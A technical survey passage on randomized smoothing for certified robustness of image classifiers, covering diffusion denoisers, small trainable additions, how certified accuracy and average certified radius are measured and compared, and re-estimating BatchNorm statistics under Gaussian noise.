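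*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman et al., 2020) keeps the classifier unchanged and adds a second network D that removes noise from its input, so the base classifier becomes f(x + δ) = classifier(D(x + δ)). One can train D to reproduce the clean image, or to make the classifier's output on the denoised image match its output on the clean one. Matching the outputs gave better results, according to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour et al., 2025). The method reached 33% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5, compared with 49% for Gaussian augmentation.

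Carlini and colleagues improved on this in 2022, in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, by using a pretrained diffusion model as the denoiser. A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. During training it receives a mixture of a clean image x and standard Gaussian noise ε,

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

and predicts ε. The step number t sets the proportions, with ᾱ_t falling from near 1 to near 0 as t grows. Dividing x_t by √ᾱ_t gives the clean image plus noise at level √((1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t). To denoise a copy with noise at level σ, one therefore picks the t at which this expression equals σ, multiplies the copy by √ᾱ_t to get x_t, and computes

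x̂ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε̂) / √ᾱ_t

where ε̂ is the model's prediction of the noise. Image generation usually takes many small steps, but a single step is faster here and stops errors from accumulating. Many diffusion models expect pixels scaled from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, in which case the noise level doubles and t has to match 2σ.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, re-ran this method at fixed noise levels with 10,000 copies per image. They obtained these certified accuracies (%):

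| Test set and noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 28.6 | 11.2 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 19.3 | 10.3 | 4.9 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |

The zeros occur where the radius exceeds 3.20σ, the largest that can be certified with 10,000 noisy copies. On ImageNet, the denoiser and classifier together do far better than a ResNet-50 trained with Gaussian augmentation, but they are also far larger. The denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million, against about 25 million for the ResNet-50. On CIFAR-10, where the denoiser has 50 million parameters and the classifier has 87 million, the untuned combination still falls short of SmoothAdv at radius 1.0.

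Certification is slow because every noisy copy has to pass through the denoiser. On one A800 graphics card, Lei and colleagues needed 3 minutes 52 seconds per ImageNet image for 10,000 copies, compared with 1 minute 20 seconds for 100,000 copies with a noise-trained network, so each copy took about 29 times as long. At this speed, 50,000 images would take about 134 days. The original method needed about half that time on an older card, with ten times as many copies.

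### How a diffusion denoiser shifts the classifier's inputs

The denoised image is not the clean image. Hedayatnia and colleagues substitute the definition of x_t into the denoising formula, which at the chosen step reduces to

x̂ = x + σ · (ε − ε̂)

Any error in the predicted noise therefore ends up in the classifier's input, multiplied by σ. Some error is unavoidable because strong noise destroys detail, so the best single prediction is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. In a test on 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distance between clean and denoised images grew steadily with σ. Hedayatnia and colleagues call this a covariate shift, meaning the classifier receives inputs from a different distribution than the one it was trained on.

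Carlini and colleagues had already improved their results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune it on images with noise that is unusually hard for the classifier. They draw random noise for a training image, change the noise in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train the classifier on the denoised result. They usually make one such change per image and keep the diffusion model fixed.

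| Classifier behind the denoiser | CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | ImageNet, 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 61.4 | 45.2 | 30.6 | 23.0 | 62 | 54 | 30 | 13 |
| Fine-tuned, random noise | 69.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 68 | 59 | 39 | 22 |
| Fine-tuned, worst-case noise | 69.6 | 62.8 | 54.6 | 46.6 | 74 | 64 | 40 | 29 |

Most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 comes from fine-tuning on denoised images, rather than from using worst-case noise. At radius 1.0, fine-tuning with random noise raises certified accuracy by about 20 points, and worst-case noise adds another 4. The ImageNet figures come from only 100 test images, so the one-point gain at radius 2.0 corresponds to one image.

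It is less clear that the extra gain comes from correcting the noise estimate. Adding Δ to the noise is equivalent to moving the clean image by σΔ, so the procedure amounts to adversarial training through the denoiser, much like SmoothAdv with one noisy copy. SmoothAdv improves certificates even without a denoiser, and the same effect may explain the gain here.

### Small trainable additions

Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, freeze a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters and train a small addition to it on noisy images, using the same loss as Gaussian augmentation. One variant, LoRA, adds a product of two thin matrices to some of the network's weight matrices and has only 81,000 trainable parameters in total. On ImageNet at σ = 0.5, they report 61% for LoRA and 62% for fine-tuning the whole network. Their plots show a diffusion denoiser slightly ahead of LoRA.

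Their CIFAR-10 figures, 98.2% at σ = 0.25 and 94.6% at σ = 1.0, need more caution. The table compares them with other papers' results as if all were listed by noise level, but the other results are listed by radius. The 94.6% is also surprisingly high, since the diffusion-denoised classifier reaches only 48% at σ = 1.0, even at radius 0. One possible explanation, which can only be checked in the code, is that the noise was added after the images were enlarged. This type of transformer usually takes 224 × 224 images, seven times as wide and tall as those in CIFAR-10, and averaging over 7 × 7 blocks would remove most of the noise. Radii measured on the enlarged images would then be seven times too large for the originals.

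*Certifying Adapters* (Deng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) keeps a pretrained feature extractor frozen and adds the output of a small trainable network to its features before the final layer. It reports certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 65.1% at radius 1.0 and 43.9% at radius 2.25, where the best other method in its table reaches 19%. A radius of 2.25 requires σ = 1.0 and a top-class probability above 98.8%, so the network would have to label nearly every heavily noisy copy correctly for 44% of the test images. The 2025 comparison tables of Lei and colleagues and of Hedayatnia and colleagues omit this result, and it should count as unconfirmed until someone reproduces it.

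### The strongest results of 2025 and 2026

Lei and colleagues built a single network that needs no denoiser. They pretrain a vision transformer on pairs of noisy images, made by adding the same noise to the same clean image at two slightly different levels. The network learns similar representations for the two images in a pair and distinct ones for different clean images. They then fine-tune it separately for each σ with the consistency loss. Their largest model takes 1 minute 41 seconds to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies. A smaller one takes 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and still reaches 62.6% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

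| ImageNet, certified accuracy (%) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 100 images | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 |
| Lei and colleagues, 500 images | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 |

The higher figures come from a 552-million-parameter denoiser and an 87-million-parameter classifier that was already pretrained, possibly on more than the ImageNet training set. Lei and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet. The 56% at radius 1.5 was measured on 100 images, so its 95% confidence interval is roughly 46 to 66%, still above the 36 to 44% interval for Lei and colleagues. Progress at radius 0.5 since 2022 is uncertain, because Fu and Wang quote 71.1% for Carlini and colleagues, only three points below the best 2025 figure.

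No method has the highest certified accuracy at every radius on CIFAR-10. Excluding unconfirmed figures, the highest at radii 0.75 and 1.0 are 54.6% and 46.6%, which Hedayatnia and colleagues obtained with a ResNet-110 behind the denoiser. Lei and colleagues reached 73.4% at radius 0.25 and 61.4% at 0.5. The 2019 SmoothAdv models that used extra images scored higher at both of these radii, although later papers report at most 74.9% for SmoothAdv at radius 0.25.

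*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) claims higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing and certification nearly ten times as fast. It replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a linear approximation of the network, so its radii depend on how accurate that approximation is. Its CIFAR-10 figures of 76 to 86% are for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to the pixels, so they can't be compared directly with ℓ2 results. Even among ℓ2 results, a fair comparison must account for the test images, the number of noisy copies and the choice of σ.

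### Choosing by access, compute and number of noise levels

If the user cannot change the classifier's weights, for example because it runs behind an online service, a diffusion denoiser is the natural choice. It needs no training, and its main drawback is the time each certificate takes. If the user can change the stored BatchNorm statistics, re-estimating them under noise takes even less computation.

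For a user who has access to the weights but little computing power for training, LoRA is worth trying first because it adds almost no computation per noisy copy. For a user who already has a diffusion denoiser, fine-tuning the classifier on the denoiser's output is a good option, since this helped a lot on CIFAR-10.

For training from scratch, consistency regularization is a better default than plain Gaussian augmentation when certified accuracy at medium and large radii matters. It is a poor choice if accuracy at radius 0 matters most. On ImageNet, Lei and colleagues list 55% at that radius for consistency regularization and 67% for Gaussian augmentation. SmoothAdv also reaches 67%, and its higher certified accuracy on ImageNet may justify the longer training.

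Training with noise normally requires a separate network for each σ, whereas a single diffusion denoiser handles different noise levels by changing the step t. Deng and colleagues combine adapters for several noise levels on one frozen network. Another option is to pretrain a network on mixed noise levels with a suitable normalisation layer.

Sun and colleagues let σ vary between images. A second smoothed classifier chooses σ from 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 by majority vote, and the main classifier then certifies the label at that level. The final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii, because an attacker could otherwise change the choice of σ. Certification takes 22.6 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1. The method beat an earlier one with variable σ at most radii, but in their tables a fixed σ of 0.5 gives higher certified accuracy at moderate radii, with 49.5% against 45.3% on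 CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 52.4% against 48.0% on ImageNet at radius 1.0. Varying σ helps only a user who also needs certificates beyond radius 1.6, the largest that σ = 0.5 can certify with 10,000 noisy copies.

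## Measuring and comparing certified accuracy at a radius

A certificate covers one input, so classifiers are usually compared by their certified accuracy at a chosen radius over a whole test set. This figure depends on several settings besides the classifier, so two published percentages are often less comparable than they look.

### From individual radii to a percentage

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that g labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. For m test images x₁, …, x_m with correct labels y₁, …, y_m,

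CA(r) = (number of images with g(xᵢ) = yᵢ and R(xᵢ) ≥ r) / m

Because the exact probabilities cannot be computed, Cohen and colleagues report an approximate certified accuracy, which is the fraction of test images for which CERTIFY returns the correct label and a radius of at least r. Abstentions and wrong labels both count as failures. A few of the counted certificates may be false, but correcting for this made almost no visible difference on 500 ImageNet images. Most papers omit the word "approximate".

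Suppose we certify ten images with σ = 0.5, 100,000 noisy copies and α = 0.001, and get these invented results:

| Image | Votes for the guessed label | Guess correct? | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | yes | 1.91 |
| 2 | 98% | yes | 1.01 |
| 3 | 97% | yes | 0.93 |
| 4 | 92% | yes | 0.69 |
| 5 | 85% | yes | 0.51 |
| 6 | 75% | yes | 0.33 |
| 7 | 60% | yes | 0.12 |
| 8 | 96% | no | 0.86 |
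| 9 | 55% | no | 0.06 |
| 10 | 48% | yes | abstains |

At radius 0.75, images 1, 2 and 3 count, so certified accuracy is 30%. Image 8 has a radius of 0.86, but its label is wrong, so it fails at every radius. Repeating the count at other radii gives:

| Radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified accuracy | 70% | 60% | 50% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% |

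The correct label for image 10 gets less than half of the votes, so the image fails even at radius 0, although that label may well be the most common one. If the runner-up had 20%, the general formula, which bounds the two labels separately, would certify a radius of about 0.19 and raise certified accuracy at radius 0 to 80%. The choice of radius formula can therefore change certified accuracy even when the classifier stays the same.

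Some papers also report accuracy among only the certified images, which *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) calls conditional certified accuracy. In the example, four images have a radius of at least 0.75 and three of them have the correct label, so conditional certified accuracy is 75%, while ordinary certified accuracy is 30%. A conditional figure can improve simply because difficult images are excluded. The method in the same paper predicts angles instead of labels. Its reported mean error falls from 3.90° at radius 0.15 to 1.94° at radius 0.25, but the method certifies only 5% of the data at the larger radius.

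### Reading a certified accuracy curve

The curve of certified accuracy against r never rises, because each correctly labelled image counts only until r passes its own radius. Its value at r = 0 is the ordinary accuracy of g, with abstentions counted as errors. Papers often call this value standard or clean accuracy, but it is not the accuracy of f on clean images.

The curve drops to zero at the ceiling, which is 1.91 in the example. This drop is not evidence of how robust g is beyond that point. If the curve is still high just before the drop, many images had nearly unanimous votes, and more copies would have certified some of them at larger radii.

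The curve also shows how the vote shares are distributed, because each radius r corresponds to a top-class probability of Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.5, the thresholds are:

| Radius | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-class probability needed | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.977 | 0.9987 |

The differences in vote share that determine the curve are therefore large in its left half and very small in its right half. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that nobody can state in general how much a smaller sample reduces certified accuracy at a given radius. This is because the loss depends on how many images have a top-class probability just above the threshold, which varies with the model and the data.

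### How curves for different noise levels cross

Cohen and colleagues trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, each with a different noise level, and certified each one at the level used in its training. They obtained these certified accuracies (%) on 500 test images:

| Noise level | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
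| σ = 0.5 | 57 | 46 | 37 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 1.0 | 44 | 38 | 33 | 26 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

A larger σ gives a larger certified radius for the same top-class probability, but it also lowers that probability. To certify radius 0.5, the network with σ = 0.25 needs a top-class probability of 0.977, while the network with σ = 1.0 needs only 0.69. The network with σ = 0.25 still certifies more images at that radius, because fewer images reach 0.69 at σ = 1.0 than reach 0.977 at σ = 0.25.

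The ceiling alone is not enough to choose σ, because a larger noise level can overtake a smaller one well before the smaller one's ceiling. On ImageNet, the network with σ = 0.5 stays ahead of the one with σ = 1.0 until close to its ceiling of 1.91, and it still leads by three points at radius 1.5. On CIFAR-10 the curves cross earlier. The networks with σ = 0.25 and σ = 0.5 are almost level at radius 0.5, with 42% and 43%, but at 0.75 the network with σ = 0.5 leads by 32% to 25%, even though the ceiling for σ = 0.25 is 0.95.

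### Tables that take the best σ at each radius

Many papers summarise such results by listing only the highest certified accuracy at each radius. For the three ImageNet networks this gives:

| Radius | Best σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy of that network at radius 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | 19% | 44% |
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 12% | 44% |

The entry for radius 2.0 corrects the misprint in the summary table that Cohen and colleagues published.

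No single network achieves all four certified accuracies. A user who wants certificates at radius 3.0 has to use σ = 1.0, and so gets a certified accuracy of 38% instead of 49% at radius 0.5, and 44% instead of 67% at radius 0. A best-σ table shows how well a training method can do if the relevant radius is known in advance.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* avoids this problem by choosing, for each method, the single σ that gives the largest area under the certified accuracy curve. All the figures for a method then come from the same model. However, that σ may be a poor choice for the radius a particular user cares about.

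The relevant radius depends on the attack. If an attacker can change each of d input values by up to ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate covers the whole attack if its radius exceeds ε√d. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) calculates that an attack with ε = 0.05 on its data can have an ℓ2 norm of about 0.19 to 0.26, so its certificates at radii 0.05 and 0.15 do not fully cover the attack.

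For images the required radii are much larger. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and a common attack size is ε = 8/255, which gives a radius of 1.74. For ImageNet images of 224 × 224 pixels and ε = 4/255, the radius is about 6.1, which is larger than any certificate with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies can reach.

### Average certified radius

The average certified radius, or ACR, reduces the whole curve to one number. It is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting wrong answers and abstentions as zero. In the ten-image example, the radii for the seven correct predictions add up to 5.50, so the ACR is 0.55.

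The ACR equals the area under the certified accuracy curve. An image with radius R adds 1/m to the height of the curve from 0 to R, which is a strip of area R/m. Adding the strips for all correctly labelled images gives the mean radius:

ACR = ∫₀^∞ CA(r) dr

This makes it possible to check a published ACR against the certified accuracies printed beside it. Nandy and colleagues list the following results for a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.5:

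| Radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 62.13% |
| 0.25 | 51.68% |
| 0.5 | 40.38% |
| 0.75 | 30.25% |
| 1.0 | 20.81% |
| 1.25 | 13.36% |
| 1.5 | 7.71% |
| 1.75 | 3.38% |
| 2.0 | 0% |

If we join the points with straight lines, the area is

0.25 × (0.6213/2 + 0.5168 + 0.4038 + 0.3025 + 0.2081 + 0.1336 + 0.0771 + 0.0338) ≈ 0.497

The reported ACR is 0.494. Joining the points with straight lines gives a slightly higher value, as expected, because most of the curve lies below those lines. Because the curve never rises, the ACR must lie between 0.419 and 0.574 whatever the curve's shape between the points, so a reported value outside that range would be a mistake.

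The ACR can be defended as a summary because it has a clear meaning. Dividing it by the ceiling gives the average height of the curve, here 0.494/1.91, or about 26%. This is the share of images with a correct certificate against an attack whose norm is equally likely to take any value from 0 to the ceiling, though few users face such an attack.

It also hides a lot. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, give results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with consistency regularization at σ = 0.5, and Nandy and colleagues quote different results for the same method and noise level:

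| Source of the figures | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 16.0% |
| Nandy and colleagues | 0.726 | 52.3% | 45.1% | 37.8% | 29.9% | 25.2% |

The two networks presumably had different penalty weights. Their average certified radii (ACRs) differ by little more than 1%, but one is about 12 points more accurate at radius 0, while the other's certified accuracy is 9 points higher at radius 1.75.

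Dividing the ACR by σ, as *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) does, helps when the scale of the data varies between models, but it can be misleading for images on a fixed pixel scale. Sun and colleagues report ACRs of 0.476, 0.733 and 0.875 for noise-trained ImageNet networks at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. Dividing these by σ gives 1.90, 1.47 and 0.88, which reverses the ranking.

### What a constant answer scores

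Take the constant classifier that always returns "frog". On a test set with ten equally common classes, it is correct on 10% of the images. With 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, its certified accuracy is therefore 10% at every radius up to the ceiling of 3.81σ, and its ACR is

0.1 × 3.81σ = 0.381σ

At σ = 0.5, a classifier that has learned nothing has an average certified radius (ACR) of 0.19. Nandy and colleagues report a lower ACR, 0.154, for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with its original BatchNorm statistics.

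The same floor applies to certified accuracy at large radii. Sun and colleagues report that a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network with σ = 1.0 has a certified accuracy of 13.1% at radius 1.5, 9.2% at 1.75 and 6.0% at 2.0. A constant answer would score higher from radius 1.75 onwards. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the floor is 0.1% and hardly matters.

On unbalanced data the floor can be very high, because a classifier can score well by always predicting the majority class. If 80% of the test traffic belonged to one class, such a classifier would have a certified accuracy of 80% at every radius up to the ceiling. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* argues that certified accuracy prevents this because the label also has to be correct, but the majority label would be correct for 80% of the inputs. For such data one needs certified accuracy for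 each class.

Sun and colleagues prove that a constant classifier can reach any ACR, however large, given enough noisy copies. This is true but has little practical force when there are ten classes. For K balanced classes, an ACR above M requires

n > ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ)

(The published proof swaps the numerator and denominator of this fraction.) The constant classifier would need about 150 million copies per image to match the reported ACR of 0.534 for a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 1.0.

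### The case against ranking models by ACR

More seriously, the ranking of two models can depend on the number of noisy copies. Sun and colleagues compare two hypothetical classifiers on a balanced two-class test set, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001. One predicts the same class for every image, and the other gives every image its correct label with probability 0.9.

| Noisy copies | ACR, constant answer | ACR, correct with probability 0.9 |
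|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice. With 100,000 noisy copies, the constant classifier has an average certified radius of about 1.90, against 1.26 for the second classifier, although it is wrong on half the images and the second classifier is right on all of them. The certified accuracy curves show this difference. The second classifier certifies 100% of images up to a radius of about 1.26 and none beyond it, while the constant classifier certifies 50% up to 3.81.

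The constant classifier gains so much because the radius rises steeply near p_A = 1. The slope of the radius is

dR/dp_A = σ / φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A))

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The slope is about 2.6σ at a top-class probability of 0.6, 38σ at 0.99 and 2,500σ at 0.9999. Raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.76σ to the radius of that image. Bringing another image from 0 to 0.76 adds slightly less, even though that image goes from a wrong label to a correct one.

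Sun and colleagues believe this has steered research in the wrong direction. Of the 13 conference papers from 2020 to 2024 that they reviewed, seven claimed the best results so far based on ACR, without higher certified accuracy at every radius. To test how much focusing on easy images raises ACR, they designed a training method that deliberately neglects hard ones. It starts with Gaussian augmentation and later discards training images whose correct label gets too few votes. It then trains more often on images with large radii and replaces random noise with noise of the same length that is more likely to cause an error.

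The table compares this method with others on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. CAT-RS, from 2023, uses different training losses for easy and hard images.

| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Neglecting hard images | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

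The method discarded 20% of the training images and still had the highest ACR. Its lead over CAT-RS at this noise level is too small to distinguish from variation between training runs, since three runs averaged 0.7587 with a standard deviation of 0.0011. At σ = 1.0, where the method discarded 42% of the training images, the lead is clear (0.844 against 0.815). On ImageNet, the method's improvement in ACR over Gaussian augmentation was 85 to 97% of the best competing method's.

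This is good evidence that a classifier with a higher ACR need not be better on most images, but weaker evidence about why accuracy at radius 0 falls. When Sun and colleagues discarded the hard images and changed nothing else, accuracy at radius 0 was 68.4%, almost the same as with Gaussian augmentation, and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7% to 29.0%. When the harder noise was the only change, accuracy at radius 0 fell to 63.4%, so the harder noise seems to lower it more than discarding the images does.

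There seems to be no published reply to the criticism. Sun and colleagues themselves accept that newer training methods have made real progress at large radii, and the table supports this, so it would be wrong to dismiss those methods for being reported with ACR. But a higher ACR alone is a poor reason to choose one model over another, particularly for an application where many inputs are hard to classify.

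### Reporting the distribution of vote shares

In place of ACR, Sun and colleagues recommend the best certified accuracy at each radius when everybody uses the same n and α. When these settings vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with about 100,000 copies per image. Anyone can then work out the curve for a smaller sample without running the network again:

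1. Choose a radius, a number of copies and a failure probability.
2. Find the smallest p_A that is typically enough to certify that radius with that many copies.
3. Look up the share of test images with the correct label and at least that p_A.

For σ = 1.0, a radius of 0.5, 100 copies and α = 0.01, the smallest sufficient p_A is 0.81. The paper's own CIFAR-10 network reaches this value on 31.6% of test images, compared with a certified accuracy of 36.5% in the usual setting. The result is an expected value, because the random noise makes each run slightly different.

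The distribution also gives a strict test of whether one model is better than another at the same σ. Model A is better than model B if, for every p from 0.5 to 1, a larger share of images have a top-class probability of at least p under A than under B. Often neither model passes, and the user has to decide which radii matter. For example, Gaussian augmentation beats all the other methods for p between 0.5 and about 0.65, so none of them is better than Gaussian augmentation by this test.

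### Sampling error in the test set

A certified accuracy measured on m test images has a standard error of about

√(CA · (1 − CA) / m)

With 500 ImageNet images and a certified accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.4 points either way. The 49% at radius 0.5 is therefore compatible with 45 to 53% on the full test set. The 12% at radius 3.0 has a standard error of 1.5 points. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the standard error near 50% is 0.5 points.

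Many published differences on ImageNet are smaller than this. At σ = 0.5 and radius 0.5, Sun and colleagues list 50.2% for consistency regularization and 50.0% for another method, SmoothMix, which is a difference of one image out of 500.

Testing both models on the same images allows a more precise comparison. If, out of m images, b are certified correctly at the radius only for model A and c only for model B, the difference in certified accuracy is (b − c)/m, with a standard error of roughly √(b + c)/m. With b = 30, c = 12 and m = 500, model A leads by 3.6 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the lead is probably real. If each model were tested on a different set of 500 images, the standard error would be about 3.2 points, and the same lead could easily be due to chance.

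Training the same network again also changes the result, though by less. Sun and colleagues found standard deviations of 0.05 to 0.44 points in certified accuracy over three runs on CIFAR-10, depending on σ and the radius.

Choosing the best σ on the test set also biases the measured accuracy upward. If three noise levels were equally good and their errors on 500 images were independent, the highest of the three results would exceed the true value by about 1.9 points on average. The bias is smaller in practice because the models are tested on the same images, but it always favours the method with more settings to choose from.

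### A checklist for a fair comparison

*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure, counts the lack of clear criteria for practitioners among the field's main gaps. For certified accuracy under Gaussian smoothing, these points cover most of what can go wrong:

- Noise level: check whether a row of results comes from one σ or from the best σ at each radius. The noise in training should also match the noise in certification. Cohen and colleagues found lower certified accuracy when the two differed, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much.
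- Noisy copies: at σ = 0.5, a certified accuracy of zero at radius 1.75 is unavoidable with 10,000 copies but not with 100,000.
- Failure probability: α should be the same for both models, although Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy is not very sensitive to it.
- Radius formula: both models need the same one. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* notes that the general formula gains most over the two-label one at large σ.
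- Test images: both models need the same images. If the comparison uses a subset, the number of images and the rule for selecting them should be public.
- Choice of settings: the authors should choose σ and the training settings on images outside the test set.
- Training data: extra images or a pretrained network can account for more of a gain than the training method does.
- Strength of the baseline: on CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, Gaussian augmentation reached 42% at radius 0.5 in 2019. Sun and colleagues got 50.0% from the same method and architecture with four noisy copies of each image per training step.
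- Pixel scale: radii are comparable only if both use the same scale. In one comparison with an older method, Cohen and colleagues adopted that method's preprocessing, and they warn that those CIFAR-10 radii do not match the others in their own paper.

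## Re-estimating BatchNorm statistics under noise

BatchNorm adaptation needs neither retraining nor a denoiser. How much accuracy it can restore depends on what the noise does to each channel.

### How noise changes a channel

A convolutional layer computes each number in a channel as a weighted sum of the values in a small patch of its input. The weights w are the channel's filter. When noise η is added to a patch x, the sum becomes

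w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The term w·η is a sum of independent normal variables, so it has mean 0 and variance σ²‖w‖², whatever the image shows. In the first layer, noise therefore leaves the mean of a channel alone and raises its variance from v to

v + σ²‖w‖²

In a hypothetical channel with a clean mean of 0, a clean variance of 1 and ‖w‖² = 16, noise at σ = 0.5 adds 0.25 × 16 = 4 to the variance, for a total of 5. A BatchNorm layer that still divides by the clean standard deviation of 1 outputs values with a standard deviation of √5, or about 2.24 (with γ = 1 and β = 0). Re-estimating the variance as 5 returns the output standard deviation to 1.

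If f first divides the pixels by their standard deviation, it divides the noise by the same number. The first colour channel of CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of 0.247, so noise at σ = 0.5 reaches the filter at 0.5/0.247, or about 2.0, and this value replaces σ in the formula.

Noise affects some filters far more than others. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a filter that subtracts one from the other gives small values on clean images. Suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.061, as in CIFAR-10, and a correlation of 0.95 (an invented value). At σ = 0.5, two filters with ‖w‖ = 1 give:

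| Filter | Clean variance | Noisy variance | Standard deviation after the old BatchNorm statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds the two pixels | 0.119 | 0.369 | 1.76 |
| Subtracts one from the other | 0.003 | 0.253 | 9.1 |

Later layers then receive the second channel at nine times its usual strength and the first at less than twice, which changes both the overall scale and the relative strength of the channels.

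The means also shift deeper in the network. Most image networks follow BatchNorm with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If a normal variable has mean 0 and standard deviation s, its mean after a ReLU is s/√(2π), or about 0.40s. In the channel with ‖w‖² = 16, the mean after the ReLU rises from 0.40 to 0.89 if the network keeps the old statistics. The next layer's filters add up these raised values, so its stored means and variances are both wrong.

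Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, observed such shifts in a small CIFAR-10 network. They recorded the outputs of its BatchNorm layers on images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise and blur. Many outputs fell outside their training range when the layers used the stored statistics, but moved back into it when the layers used statistics computed on the corrupted images. Predictions also tended to be worse for corruptions that moved the last hidden layer's values further from their training distribution.

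### What new statistics can restore

Adaptation scales the signal and the noise equally, so it does not remove any noise. In the channel with a total variance of 5, the image contributes 1 and the noise 4. Dividing the channel's values by √5 reduces these variances to 0.2 and 0.8, so the signal-to-noise ratio is still one to four. Adaptation helps because later layers receive values in the range they were trained on. If those layers average over many positions or channels, they may still recover the signal.

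The channel that subtracts neighbouring pixels shows the limit of adaptation. Only about 1% of its noisy variance comes from the image, so after adaptation its output is almost pure noise at normal strength. A network that relies heavily on such channels will stay inaccurate. This may partly explain why adversarially trained networks gain much more from adaptation than networks trained on clean images.

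Re-estimating the statistics also does not restore the correlations between channels, because BatchNorm normalizes each channel separately. Nado and colleagues found that adaptation brought the covariances in the last layers of the CIFAR-10 network closer to their training values, but they still did not match.

Every BatchNorm layer needs new statistics. When Nado and colleagues adapted only the last one, the network did worse than with no adaptation. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, measured how far the statistics of a ResNet-50 shifted on corrupted images. They found the largest shifts in early and late layers that reduce the image's resolution, so correcting only one end of the network would leave large shifts at the other.

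### The adaptation procedure

Nandy and colleagues adapt the network first and then certify with it. Their procedure comes down to these steps:

1. Choose a varied adaptation set of clean images, independent of the input to be certified. Ordinary training images will do.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise at level σ to each image, on the same pixel scale as in certification.
3. Switch the BatchNorm layers of a copy of the network to training mode and run the noisy images through it, without updating any weights.
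4. Store the resulting mean and variance for each channel.
5. Switch the copy to evaluation mode and freeze it.
6. Run CERTIFY at the same σ, with the frozen copy as f.

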